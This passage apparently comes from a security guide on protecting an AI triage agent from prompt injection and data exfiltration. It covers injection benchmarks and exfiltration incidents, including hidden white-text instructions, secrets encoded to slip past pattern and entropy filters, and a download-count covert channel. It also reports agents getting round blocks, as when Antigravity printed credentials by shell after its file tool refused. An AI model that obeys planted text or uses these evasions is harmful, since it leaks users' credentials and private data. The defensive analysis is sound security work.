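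A newer Gray Swan benchmark has 37 scenarios and about 1,800 attacks that the firm selected because they worked on several models. In some scenarios the model writes code or calls tools, and in others it operates a graphical interface. The table combines OpenAI's figures with those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
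|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The ranking is only approximate. OpenAI's model ran with its safeguards on, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against planted instructions. Later models also have an advantage, because contestants wrote the attacks in early 2026 for the models of that time.

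Cheaper models don't always do as well. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant on this benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. A team might well choose Haiku to sort tickets every night, but most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical screens, which the triage agent doesn't do.

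### A stronger attacker

A benchmark of fixed attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and Anthropic warns that it can give a false sense of security. Anthropic therefore also tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

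The first version of Shade succeeded in 9.26 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan then trained another version for longer and on a wider range of attacks. The table shows that version's results with and without probes, which are classifiers that check the text a tool returns for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
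|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 in coding scenarios was 0.3 percent within 15 attempts on the fixed benchmark, but more than half of Shade's single attempts succeeded. In July 2026 Willison quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The first version of Shade supported his claim, with a success rate of 2.68 percent against the model, but by September the stronger version succeeded in nine attempts out of ten.

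Anthropic considers this test far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up and repeated attempts increase the risk of discovery. Both points are fair, but they apply less to the triage agent. Many public projects publish their automated agents' configuration, and anyone can pay for access to the same model. A stranger could practise on a private copy and file a ticket only when the attack works.

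Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 came from another model. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's system passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64 percent of requests in the stronger test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but it may still be vulnerable, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. The safeguard against hacking left the agent relying on a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

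### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1 percent and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Anthropic reported 5 to 6 percent for Opus 4.7. The next table makes the same comparison for other models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from the newer benchmark.

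| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, as reported | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The reported figure is lower in every row. Rounding may explain some of the small gaps for the newest models. A rate of 0.05 percent rounds to 0.1 percent, and at that rate at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 5 percent of the time, close to the figure for Opus 4.7. Rounding can't explain the gap between 63 and 99 percent for Opus 4.5.

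The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in one scenario out of a thousand and never works in the other 999, its average success rate is 0.1 percent, and an attacker with 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario still succeeds only 0.1 percent of the time. Real benchmarks fall between this extreme and full independence. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, the average success rate after repeated attempts is lower than the formula predicts from the average rate for a single attempt.

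VentureBeat reported that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on graphical screens, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later test of this kind has 14 scenarios. Without safeguards, the attacker therefore probably broke 11 scenarios and not the other three.

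The average is a poor guide to how a particular target will fare. The triage agent may resist all 100 attempts or fail on the third. An attacker who learns from failures can also do better than independent guessing, and can reuse a wording once it works. Leaks at different companies may not be independent either, because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every agent that summarises it and falls for the attack.

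### When the user supplies the instructions

In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher attacked an employee instead of the model. The researcher sent an ordinary-looking email that asked the employee to run something and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step was to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

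The low attack rates above are for instructions that arrive in a web page, a file or a tool's output. The model and its classifiers can compare such an instruction with the user's request, and an order to send credentials away stands out when the user only asked for a summary of tickets. In the exercise, the order was part of the user's own request, so the model and its classifiers had no conflict to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

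OpenAI's tests of "direct" attacks don't cover this case either. In those tests, a user tries to override instructions from the developer or the system, which the employee in Anthropic's exercise wasn't trying to do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the tests only about 0.05 percent of the time.

Twenty-five runs of one prompt don't give a general rate, but the method is easy to copy. A stranger could put the same steps in a ticket under the heading "how to reproduce the bug", and a maintainer might paste them into a coding agent. Better resistance to planted instructions may not help, because the agent would receive the steps from its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every test of planted instructions, but refused malicious user requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

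According to Anthropic, only limits on the agent's environment would have worked in the exercise. Network rules could have blocked the request whatever its purpose, and file permissions could have stopped the agent from reading the credentials.

### Filters for outgoing data

Probes check what the agent reads, while other filters check what it sends. Most of the filters on outgoing text look for a known pattern or for text that seems random.

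A pattern check searches for strings with a recognisable form, such as the fixed opening characters that many services put at the start of their keys. It is fast and makes few mistakes on keys of a known type, so it is good at catching accidents, such as an agent copying a configuration file into its summary. But the check compares characters, and an agent can change every character of a key without losing any information. It can write the key backwards, as GPT-4o did in Rahman and Kim's tests, or in base64, as Copilot did in the Comment and Control attack. The prompt in Anthropic's exercise also included an instruction to encode the data before sending it. A filter can undo common encodings before it searches, but an attacker can describe a new one to the agent in a sentence.

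An entropy check looks for randomness instead of a particular form. It counts how often each character occurs in a string and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. A string of one repeated letter scores 0. The highest possible score is log₂ of the number of different characters, which a string reaches when it uses them all equally often. Random keys score high because they use many characters about equally.

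An entropy check can catch some encoded data that a pattern check misses. Base64 uses 64 characters, so a long file in base64 can score close to 6 bits per character. But an attacker can choose an encoding with a lower score. Hexadecimal uses only 16 characters, so it can't score above 4 (log₂ 16). A filter that blocks only scores above 4.0, the limit Lan and colleagues used, will pass any secret written in hexadecimal. An attacker can also split the secret into short pieces, because a piece of five characters can't score above about 2.3.

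Lowering the limit causes false alarms. Ordinary English prose scores slightly above 4, so filters usually check only long strings without spaces. Even then, a limit of 3.5 would block most of the 40-character strings that identify code changes, which the triage agent may need to include in its summary. An agent could also replace each character of the key with an ordinary word agreed in advance. Each word would pass both checks, and together they would look like a clumsy sentence.

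Neither check helps with private facts such as a salary, which have no recognisable format. For the triage agent, an outgoing filter is worth having against careless leaks, but it won't stop an attacker who expects it.

### Human approval

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of these requests. Within weeks of launch, the company saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

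The 93 percent approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 percent. It would be more useful to know how often users approve harmful requests, but Anthropic doesn't report this. It did find that experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. That can work for slow mistakes, but an agent can send a key in a single request, before anyone can interrupt.

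Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Inside it, the agent can read files and write to the workspace without asking, but has no network access by default. This cut approval prompts by 84 percent. Users can give each remaining prompt more attention, and those prompts are more likely to concern something that matters, such as a network connection.

Anthropic later added auto mode, in which a classifier approves safer actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It stops about 83 percent of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours, where the agent does more than the user wanted. Auto mode avoids the problem of users tiring of approval requests, but the classifier can also make mistakes.

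OpenAI's confirmation policy tells the model to pause for approval before certain messages, purchases and other consequential actions, and leaves the model to judge when approval is needed. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It reduced the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol exposed data from 14.1 to 8.8 percent. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, already the more careful model, was 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it. Such a policy can't help when the model doesn't recognise that an action will expose data.

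Approval also fails when the request doesn't show the danger, comes too late, or never comes. Cursor's approval window pushed the stolen WhatsApp messages out of view, and Copilot Cowork sent messages to its own user without asking. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, a stranger's repository contained a settings file with a command to run at startup. Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder, but it has since been changed to wait for the user's answer.

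The triage agent runs at night, when nobody is awake to approve its actions. The team could hold each summary until a maintainer has read it in the morning, and the delay would matter little because nobody reads the summaries earlier. The maintainer would probably notice an API key in plain text but might miss a disguised one. The agent's web requests are harder to approve because it needs the pages during the night to write the summary.

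### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals as well as researchers have used planted instructions. In the Cline case, one successful attack on a triage bot put everyone who installed the malicious release at risk.

Most of the other attacks described so far were demonstrations with no known victims. This may be because attackers still find older methods easier, or because victims don't notice. Anthropic points out that when a hostile tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

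Planted text can also spread by accident. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone realised that several internal agents read Slack. The team added a unique marker to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Is stopping 99 percent enough?

Willison holds that stopping 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security. A 1 percent failure rate would be excellent if failures were random, but attackers look for the attacks that work and can reuse them. Programmers don't accept a defence against SQL injection that works 99 times in 100, because parameterised queries work every time. A stolen key or customer list also can't be taken back. The jump from 2.68 to 90.93 percent for Opus 5 supports Willison's position, since the model was the same and only the attacker had improved.

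Others want to combine imperfect defences to keep the remaining risk tolerable. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Cherny's claim that attack success drops to "~0" when Claude Code combines a well-trained model, probes and auto mode. In Anthropic's browser tests, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and none did with auto mode and probes. But the attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and hadn't tuned them to get past auto mode.

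Layered defences are useful even if none of them is perfect. Companies employ people who sometimes fall for phishing, and limit the harm by restricting each person's access. Anthropic argues that refusing to use agents has a growing downside, so the sensible aim is to make failures rare and limit the damage. Software limits also have bugs, as the flaws in Claude Code's startup showed, and a second defence may catch what the first lets through.

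Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. If a model falls for 1 percent of attacks and a probe misses 20 percent, together they let through 0.2 percent, provided the failures are independent. But an instruction that looks like a normal part of the job can get past both, and Shade's results suggest that the failures often aren't independent. Probes cut the attack success rate by about 80 percent for Opus 5 but only about 19 percent for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks without probes, and the probes seem to have missed most of the attacks that fooled it.

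Despite their argument over 99 percent, Willison and Anthropic mostly agree on design. Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and can't be the only defense, and it puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach. They still disagree about agents whose work requires the whole lethal trifecta. Willison would avoid the combination, while Anthropic would allow it if the likely loss is small enough.

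Whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the triage agent depends mainly on what its key can do. If a stranger files one hostile ticket a night and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 31 percent. The team could accept that risk for a key that opens a test account with a small spending limit, but it is far too high for a key that can publish the project's software, as in the Cline case. The team should keep that kind of key out of the workspace.

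## Egress allowlists and credential brokers

A team can't take away all of an agent's credentials, because the agent needs some of them for its job. The triage agent calls its model provider, downloads private code and posts to Slack, and each of those services requires a credential. But the team can restrict where the agent's requests go and keep the real credentials outside the workspace while the agent uses them. Both measures depend on a proxy, a program that receives the agent's requests and forwards only those its rules allow. The proxy applies these rules even if the model follows planted text.

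### A single route out

The safest starting point is a workspace with no network connection of its own. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a container in which direct connections and name lookups fail. The only way out is a socket, a local connection point that leads to a proxy on the host machine. The proxy checks each request against an allowlist of destinations. It can refuse an unlisted name before any lookup happens, so the agent can't leak a key by looking up a name that contains it under a stranger's domain.

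Docker runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent has full administrator rights inside it and can install any software. Web requests and other TCP connections must pass through a proxy on the host, which denies them by default. Docker also blocks ICMP, and it blocks UDP, which name lookups normally use, unless the user enables it. The agent's administrator rights do little to weaken these limits because the proxy runs outside the microVM.

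Some set-ups rely on an environment variable to give programs the proxy's address. Most command-line tools use it, but the fetch function built into Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default. If the workspace has another route to the internet, programs that ignore the variable will bypass the proxy, and a hijacked agent can too. Setting the variable doesn't confine the agent, so the set-up also has to block direct connections.

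The operator can also change the rules during a task. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) gives an example in which a sandbox can reach GitHub and the package registry npm while it installs software, and the operator then blocks all web requests. If the agent later reads a hostile file, it has no web access to misuse. But packages can run their own code during installation, so the operator should add private files only after blocking web requests.

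Isolating an agent makes it harder for companies to monitor. When Anthropic put its desktop agent in a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live with their usual tools.

### What the proxy can see

Most web traffic is encrypted. A proxy that forwards an encrypted connection without decrypting it can read the hostname, but not the rest of the address, the credential or the data. It can't tell whether a request to GitHub downloads the team's code or posts that code in a stranger's repository.

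Even the hostname may be misleading, because many websites share a large hosting company's servers. In domain fronting, a program names an approved site when it opens the connection, then requests a different site inside the encrypted part. If the hosting company uses the second name to route the request, the data reaches a site that isn't on the allowlist. Anthropic's open-source sandbox for its agents may be vulnerable to this because, by default, its proxy relies on the name the program supplies.

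The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check more than the name. It presents its own certificate to the agent's program, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service. The operator must first configure the workspace to trust that certificate. Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key outside the sandbox, so code in one sandbox can't use the key to impersonate websites to another.

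Developers can avoid decryption by giving the agent a tool instead of a connection. For example, the agent calls a git tool to download a repository, and a service outside the workspace makes the authenticated request. The tool exposes only the operations its developer wrote, but someone has to write a tool for every service the agent needs.

### The credential broker

A proxy that can change requests can also act as a credential broker, a trusted process outside the workspace that adds the real secret to requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works.

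1. The user stores the real key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain. The workspace contains only a placeholder, such as the words "proxy-managed".
2. The agent sends a request with the placeholder where the key would go.
3. The proxy checks whether the destination is one of the domains assigned to that key.
4. If it is, the proxy overwrites the authentication header, the part of the request that identifies the sender, with the real key. It then forwards the request over an encrypted connection.

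In Cloudflare's version, the agent sends a plain request with no placeholder, and a small program outside the sandbox attaches the credential for that host. If the operator replaces a key there, the next request will use the new one.

Suppose such a broker holds the triage agent's API key when the hostile ticket arrives. The model reads the planted text, looks for the key and finds only the placeholder, which it sends to the attacker's server. Malicious code running in the workspace couldn't steal the real key either, because the key was never there.

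The secret can still leak in less direct ways. A service may repeat a request's headers in an error message, which returns the key to the agent. For keys that users set up themselves, Docker's proxy searches the reply and masks the key in its original form and three common encodings, but Docker warns that the proxy can't recognise every transformation. Docker can also fetch a key by running a command on the host. If that command loads a script from a folder the agent can edit, the agent can change what the host runs, so Docker tells users to keep such scripts elsewhere.

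Docker's proxy replaces placeholders only in headers, so it can't insert a Slack webhook's secret, which is part of the URL. It would work for a Slack bot token, which is sent in a header, but a bot token is more powerful and less safe than a webhook. With Cloudflare's approach, a developer could write code that receives the agent's message and forwards it to the real webhook URL.

The broker prevents an agent from stealing a credential but not from misusing the access it provides. For example, Docker keeps the private SSH key, which programs use to sign in to servers and sign code changes, on the host. The agent can't copy the key, but any process in the sandbox can ask the host to sign something with it. Docker also adds a user's GitHub token to requests for several GitHub domains, including the one for gists, which are snippets that users can publish. If the token allows it, a hijacked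 agent could publish private code there without seeing the token. A broker would not have prevented the leak in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, because the agent leaked private data through access it was supposed to have.

Preventing key theft is still worthwhile, because misuse through the broker has to pass the proxy's rules and stops when the operator shuts the sandbox down. By default, though, Docker makes a stored key available to all of a user's sandboxes. Someone who runs a risky agent beside a trusted one should assign each key to a single sandbox.

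### Claude Cowork and the stranger's API key

In January 2026, security researchers got private files out of the sandbox of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, even though it had both protections. Cowork, which is separate from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer and had access to folders the user chose. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and a proxy blocked almost all outside domains. The proxy allowed api.anthropic.com because Cowork needed it to call Anthropic's models.

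Anthropic already had a report of this weakness from Johann Rehberger, who described it in 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. At the time, Claude's chat product could run code and contact a few approved sites. One of them, the host that answers model requests, also accepts file uploads and stores each file in the account whose API key comes with the request. Rehberger planted text containing his own key, so Claude uploaded the files to his account. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, the attack needed network access, which was on by default in certain plans. SC Media quotes Rehberger's estimate that an attacker could upload multiple files of up to 30 megabytes each. OODA Loop's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* recounts that Claude resisted at first, and that the attack succeeded after Rehberger mixed in harmless code.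 Anthropic initially dismissed the report but later accepted it as a valid vulnerability.

Anthropic then released Cowork with the gap still open. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack on it. In the demonstration, the user had connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a skill, supposedly found online, for analysing them. The skill was a Word document that hid malicious instructions in white one-point type on a white background, with the lines squeezed together.

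When the user asked for an analysis, Cowork read the skill. The hidden text contained an instruction to run a command that sent the largest available file to Anthropic's upload address, with the attacker's API key in the request. The proxy allowed the request because the hostname was approved. Cowork never asked for approval. The file, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers, arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

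PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, a developer uploaded a malicious integration guide, and the larger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model, but the weakness in the proxy didn't depend on the model.

Cowork never revealed the user's credentials, but the broker's usual protection didn't help because the attacker had included a credential in the planted text. The attacker needed only a place to use it, and the allowlist permitted one.

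Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function available at the allowed destination. It concluded that it had been wrong to treat an entry as meaning that the destination was safe to contact. When Anthropic allowed its own API so that Cowork could reach a model, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. Each session gets its own token with limited permissions, and the proxy blocks any request that doesn't carry it, including requests that use someone else's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address for the agent, which is another way data could leak.

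Anthropic couldn't easily make this check on its servers. There, a Cowork request looks like one from any other program, and developers upload files to their own accounts all the time. Only the virtual machine has the information to tell its own token from one that arrived in a document. But code with full control of the machine could probably interfere with a proxy running inside it.

Docker's broker might have prevented the upload to the stranger's account as a side effect, because it overwrites the authentication header. It would have replaced the stranger's key with the user's, so the file would go to the user's own account. This would fail if the stranger could supply a key in another header that the service also accepts.

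### Other approved destinations that leaked data

Cowork's list contained a necessary destination with one function too many. Other products have leaked through entries that were wrong in different ways.

The default allowlist for the browser in Google's coding agent Antigravity included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a user asked for help with an online integration guide that contained planted text in one-point type. The agent's file tool blocked access to the file of cloud credentials, so the agent printed the file with a shell command. It then put the credentials in a webhook.site address and had its browser open that address. The attack needed the browser feature to be on, but PromptArmor found three other leaks that didn't. Google had warned users of the risk when they first opened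 the product, and it listed data exfiltration among the known issues it was working on. Willison recommends that any cloud keys a coding agent can read belong to test accounts with strict spending limits.

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, included docs.google.com in its content security policy, which tells a browser where it may load images and other content from. That domain also hosts Google Forms. A form's owner can make a link that already contains an answer, and Google records the answer as soon as anything requests the link. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a hostile email made the assistant fill such a link with the contents of other emails and present it as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form. The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail and never opened the hostile message.

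One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails this way. Superhuman received the report on a Friday night in December 2025, switched off the affected features on Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday. The same weakness then turned up in OpenAI's Codex, which had gained the ability to work with email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* dates that report to April 2026, and OpenAI has fixed the weakness. Superhuman's assistant also had a search tool that could open any web address. The image rule didn't restrict that tool, so an attacker didn't need the Google exception.

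The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce used an expired domain that was still on the allowlist. The entry, which allowed images from my-salesforce-cms.com and its subdomains, was sound when Salesforce added it, but nobody removed it when the domain's registration lapsed. Noma bought the domain and described it to Salesforce Ben as "a trusted exfiltration channel". The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce has since recovered it. Allowlists need regular checks of who owns each destination, because a stranger can acquire one without any change to the list.

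A flaw in Claude Code made it possible to leak data through Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models anyone can publish and counts how often each is downloaded. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the agent's web-fetch tool could open any page on huggingface.co without asking, even if the user had restricted the agent's tools. A hijacked agent could therefore raise the download counts of an attacker's models, and the attacker could read a secret from the public totals without needing a server or uploaded data.

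For example, an attacker might publish 120 models, one for each bit of a random 20-character key. The agent requests a file from a model to send a 1 and skips it to send a 0, so it makes about 60 requests on average. With 1,240 models, one for each possible character in each position, 20 requests would be enough. The order of the requests wouldn't matter, unlike in the letter-by-letter attack on Claude's web-fetch tool, because each model stands for a fixed position in the key. Other people's downloads could add errors, but few people download an obscure model.

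Elad Meged of the security firm Novee found this route after Anthropic closed two others. According to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Meged first got Claude Code's GitHub agent to run arbitrary code. When Anthropic removed the agent's shell, Meged leaked secrets through read commands that needed no approval, and finally through the download counts. GitLab published the advisory, *CVE-2026-54316*, on 17 June 2026. MITRE rates the flaw medium severity (6.0 out of 10), and Claude Code version 2.1.163 fixes it.

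Software can also apply a correct allowlist incorrectly. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which Claude Code checked only whether an address started with a trusted name. If docs.example were trusted, an attacker could register stranger.net and use the name docs.example.stranger.net, which would pass the check. Software should compare the whole hostname.

### Lasso and Nvidia disagree about a sandbox

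Anthropic, OpenAI and Superhuman treated leaks through approved destinations as faults in their products. When the security company Lasso reported such a leak in NemoClaw, a sandboxed set-up for the agent OpenClaw, Nvidia did not treat it as a fault. Pearl (2026) describes two attacks on NemoClaw in *Thinking Outside The Box*.

In the first, a user asks OpenClaw to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from an attacker's GitHub project. OpenClaw downloads the project and runs the usual installation command, which also starts a script in the project. The script reads OpenClaw's configuration file, which holds the user's API keys, and publishes the file in a pull request to the attacker's repository. As in the Cowork case, the script comes with the attacker's own credential, here a GitHub token.

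The first attempt failed because GitHub spotted the token in the published script and revoked it, and OpenClaw refused to run the script. Pearl then wrote a new token as emojis, which the script converted back when it ran. OpenClaw ran this version and recognised it as malicious only after the keys had leaked.

Nvidia's rules restricted programs as well as hosts, allowing only git and GitHub's command-line tool, gh, to contact GitHub. This didn't help, because the attacker's script could start either program itself. In the second attack, a malicious package tried the permitted hosts with different programs until Node.js connected to Discord. The package then used a scheduled job to send recent shell commands to Lasso's Discord server every few minutes, and edited the file that sets OpenClaw's behaviour in later sessions.

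Lasso tested an early alpha version and had to make four changes by hand, such as installing gh and letting Node.js contact Discord. Nvidia later fixed three of the gaps that required these changes. The first attack used permission to contact GitHub, which the default policy granted.

Nvidia replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its disclosure programme. It described NemoClaw as "providing sandboxed execution environments to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". Pearl agrees that the sandbox "behaved exactly as configured" but denies that it limited the impact. In TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Pearl argues that it is enough for a sandbox to behave as configured when the program inside it is predictable. An agent's behaviour depends on all the text it reads, so its operator can't foresee how it will use a permission.

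Pearl told TechTalks that without the sandbox, the same attack would have given the attacker the whole host machine, including its sign-in keys and browser cookies. A sandbox can't sensibly refuse traffic that its owner has chosen to allow, but here Nvidia made that choice by writing the default policy. Nvidia's *What Is the Best Tool for Ensuring an AI Coding Agent Cannot*, updated five days after Lasso's report, recommends NemoClaw for "enforcing egress policies that block outbound data transmission". Someone who installed it on that advice and lost their keys through the default settings could reasonably say that the product had failed, even though its enforcement had worked. Anthropic similarly said that Cowork's sandbox had worked perfectly, but it changed the proxy anyway.

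Pearl concludes that no fixed rule can fully protect an agent with outside access, and proposes checking the purpose of each outbound request. When simpler checks are inconclusive, a second model would check whether the outgoing data fits the user's original request. It would rarely slow the agent down because it would run only at the boundary, where a mistake can't be undone. But an attacker could try to fool this model too, and Lasso, which sells AI security products, has published no test of it with the attacks.

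More specific fixed rules would have stopped both attacks as Lasso ran them. The proxy could have refused to send data to any GitHub repository or Discord server that didn't belong to the user. On GitHub, the rule has to check the repository as well as the account, because a script using the victim's token could otherwise have opened a pull request in the attacker's public repository, as any GitHub user normally can.

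### Checking an allowlist entry

An allowed request leaks data if private information can influence it and a stranger can observe some effect. The team usually can't rule out the influence once the agent has read hostile text, so each entry has to pass a test about the stranger. Someone unconnected with the team might receive data at an approved destination in any of these ways:

- by opening an account, form or repository there
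- by owning the domain, or a name under it
- by reading something public that the request changes, such as a download count
- by getting the service to pass the data on, as a Microsoft Teams address did in EchoLeak

Wildcard entries, which cover every name under a domain, are especially hard to assess. Docker warns that its default list includes \*.googleapis.com, which covers many services besides Google's AI models. One of them is cloud storage, where anyone can open an account and receive files. Docker suggests listing the active rules and removing the ones a project doesn't need.

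If an agent needs access to a destination where a stranger can also receive data, the allowlist rule has to restrict more than the hostname. It can also specify the account, the path (the part of the address after the hostname) and the method, which indicates whether a request is meant to read or write.

| Case | How the stranger received data | A rule that would have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Through their own Anthropic account | Account: only the session's own token |
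| NemoClaw, first attack | In their own GitHub repository | Path: writes only to the user's repositories |
| Antigravity | At their own webhook.site address | None needed, since the entry could go |
| Superhuman | Through their own Google Form | Path: no forms |
| ForcedLeak | On a domain they had bought | None needed, since the entry could go |
| Claude Code and Hugging Face | From public download counts | Path: only models the project uses |

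The HTTP method is the weakest of the three. In the last four cases, the agent or browser sent a GET request, the kind that loads a page, so a read-only rule would not have stopped any of them. Such a rule can also block legitimate work, because git downloads code with POST requests, which are normally used to send data. Filtering by method is more useful for services that reserve one method for writing. For example, the npm registry accepts new packages through PUT requests, so blocking those would stop an agent from publishing a package there.

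The triage agent needs four kinds of destination.

| Destination | Can a stranger receive data there? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes, with their own account | Only the team's key, which the broker adds, and only the path for model requests |
| GitHub | Yes, in a public repository | A read-only token from the broker, and only the paths for downloading the team's code and tickets |
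| Slack's webhook server | Yes, with their own webhook | Only the exact path of the team's webhook |
| Pages that tickets link to | Yes, the stranger may run the server | No rule is narrow enough |

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to apply the first three rules. The team can have a separate program fetch the linked pages in advance. The Slack rule stops a hijacked agent from posting to a stranger's workspace, but the agent still controls the text of the message and the settings that tell Slack whether to fetch previews.

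## Moving notification out of the agent's workspace

The team can take both the text and the preview settings out of the agent's control by having another program write the message. The triage agent then holds no messaging credential. It saves a short status record, which a notifier process outside the workspace turns into a Slack message.

### How a notifier works

1. During its run, the agent writes a record to a file or a queue. The record has a few fields, such as a ticket number and a priority.
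2. The notifier reads the record at a time the team has chosen.
3. It checks the record against a fixed format and rejects anything that doesn't fit.
4. It puts the accepted values into a template, which supplies the rest of the wording.
5. It sends the message with its own credential, to a destination in its own settings.

A credential broker adds a secret to a request the agent has composed. A notifier composes the whole request, so the agent controls only the values that pass the check.

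The webhook's address never enters the workspace. As with a broker, this means an attacker can't use planted text or a malicious package to steal it, and so can't use it to forge summaries.

Because the record has no recipient field, planted text can't redirect the message to a stranger, as it did in the WhatsApp attack, or to a public support channel.

If the notifier runs on its own schedule, such as at seven every morning, the agent also can't use the timing of messages to send a signal. Sending each record as soon as it appears would give the agent control of the timing again. The notifier should also post a message when it finds no valid record, because the team might otherwise mistake a failed or hijacked run for a night with nothing to report.

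Sending one short message a night also limits how much data can leak. A notifier's template might produce a few hundred characters a day, far less than an agent could send with a bot token.

The agent can't use the token to read anything, because the notifier doesn't accept read requests. The notifier also gives the team a safer way to thread reports than giving the agent a bot token with broad scopes, which the team had been tempted to do. It can hold a token that only allows posting, store the identifier of the first message, and post later reports as replies to that message.

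Developers often use this pattern because they give up little by doing so. A team usually decides where its nightly report goes before the agent runs, so the model doesn't need to choose the destination. An email assistant is different, because choosing whom to answer is part of its job. A separate notifier can also report that the agent has crashed.

### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

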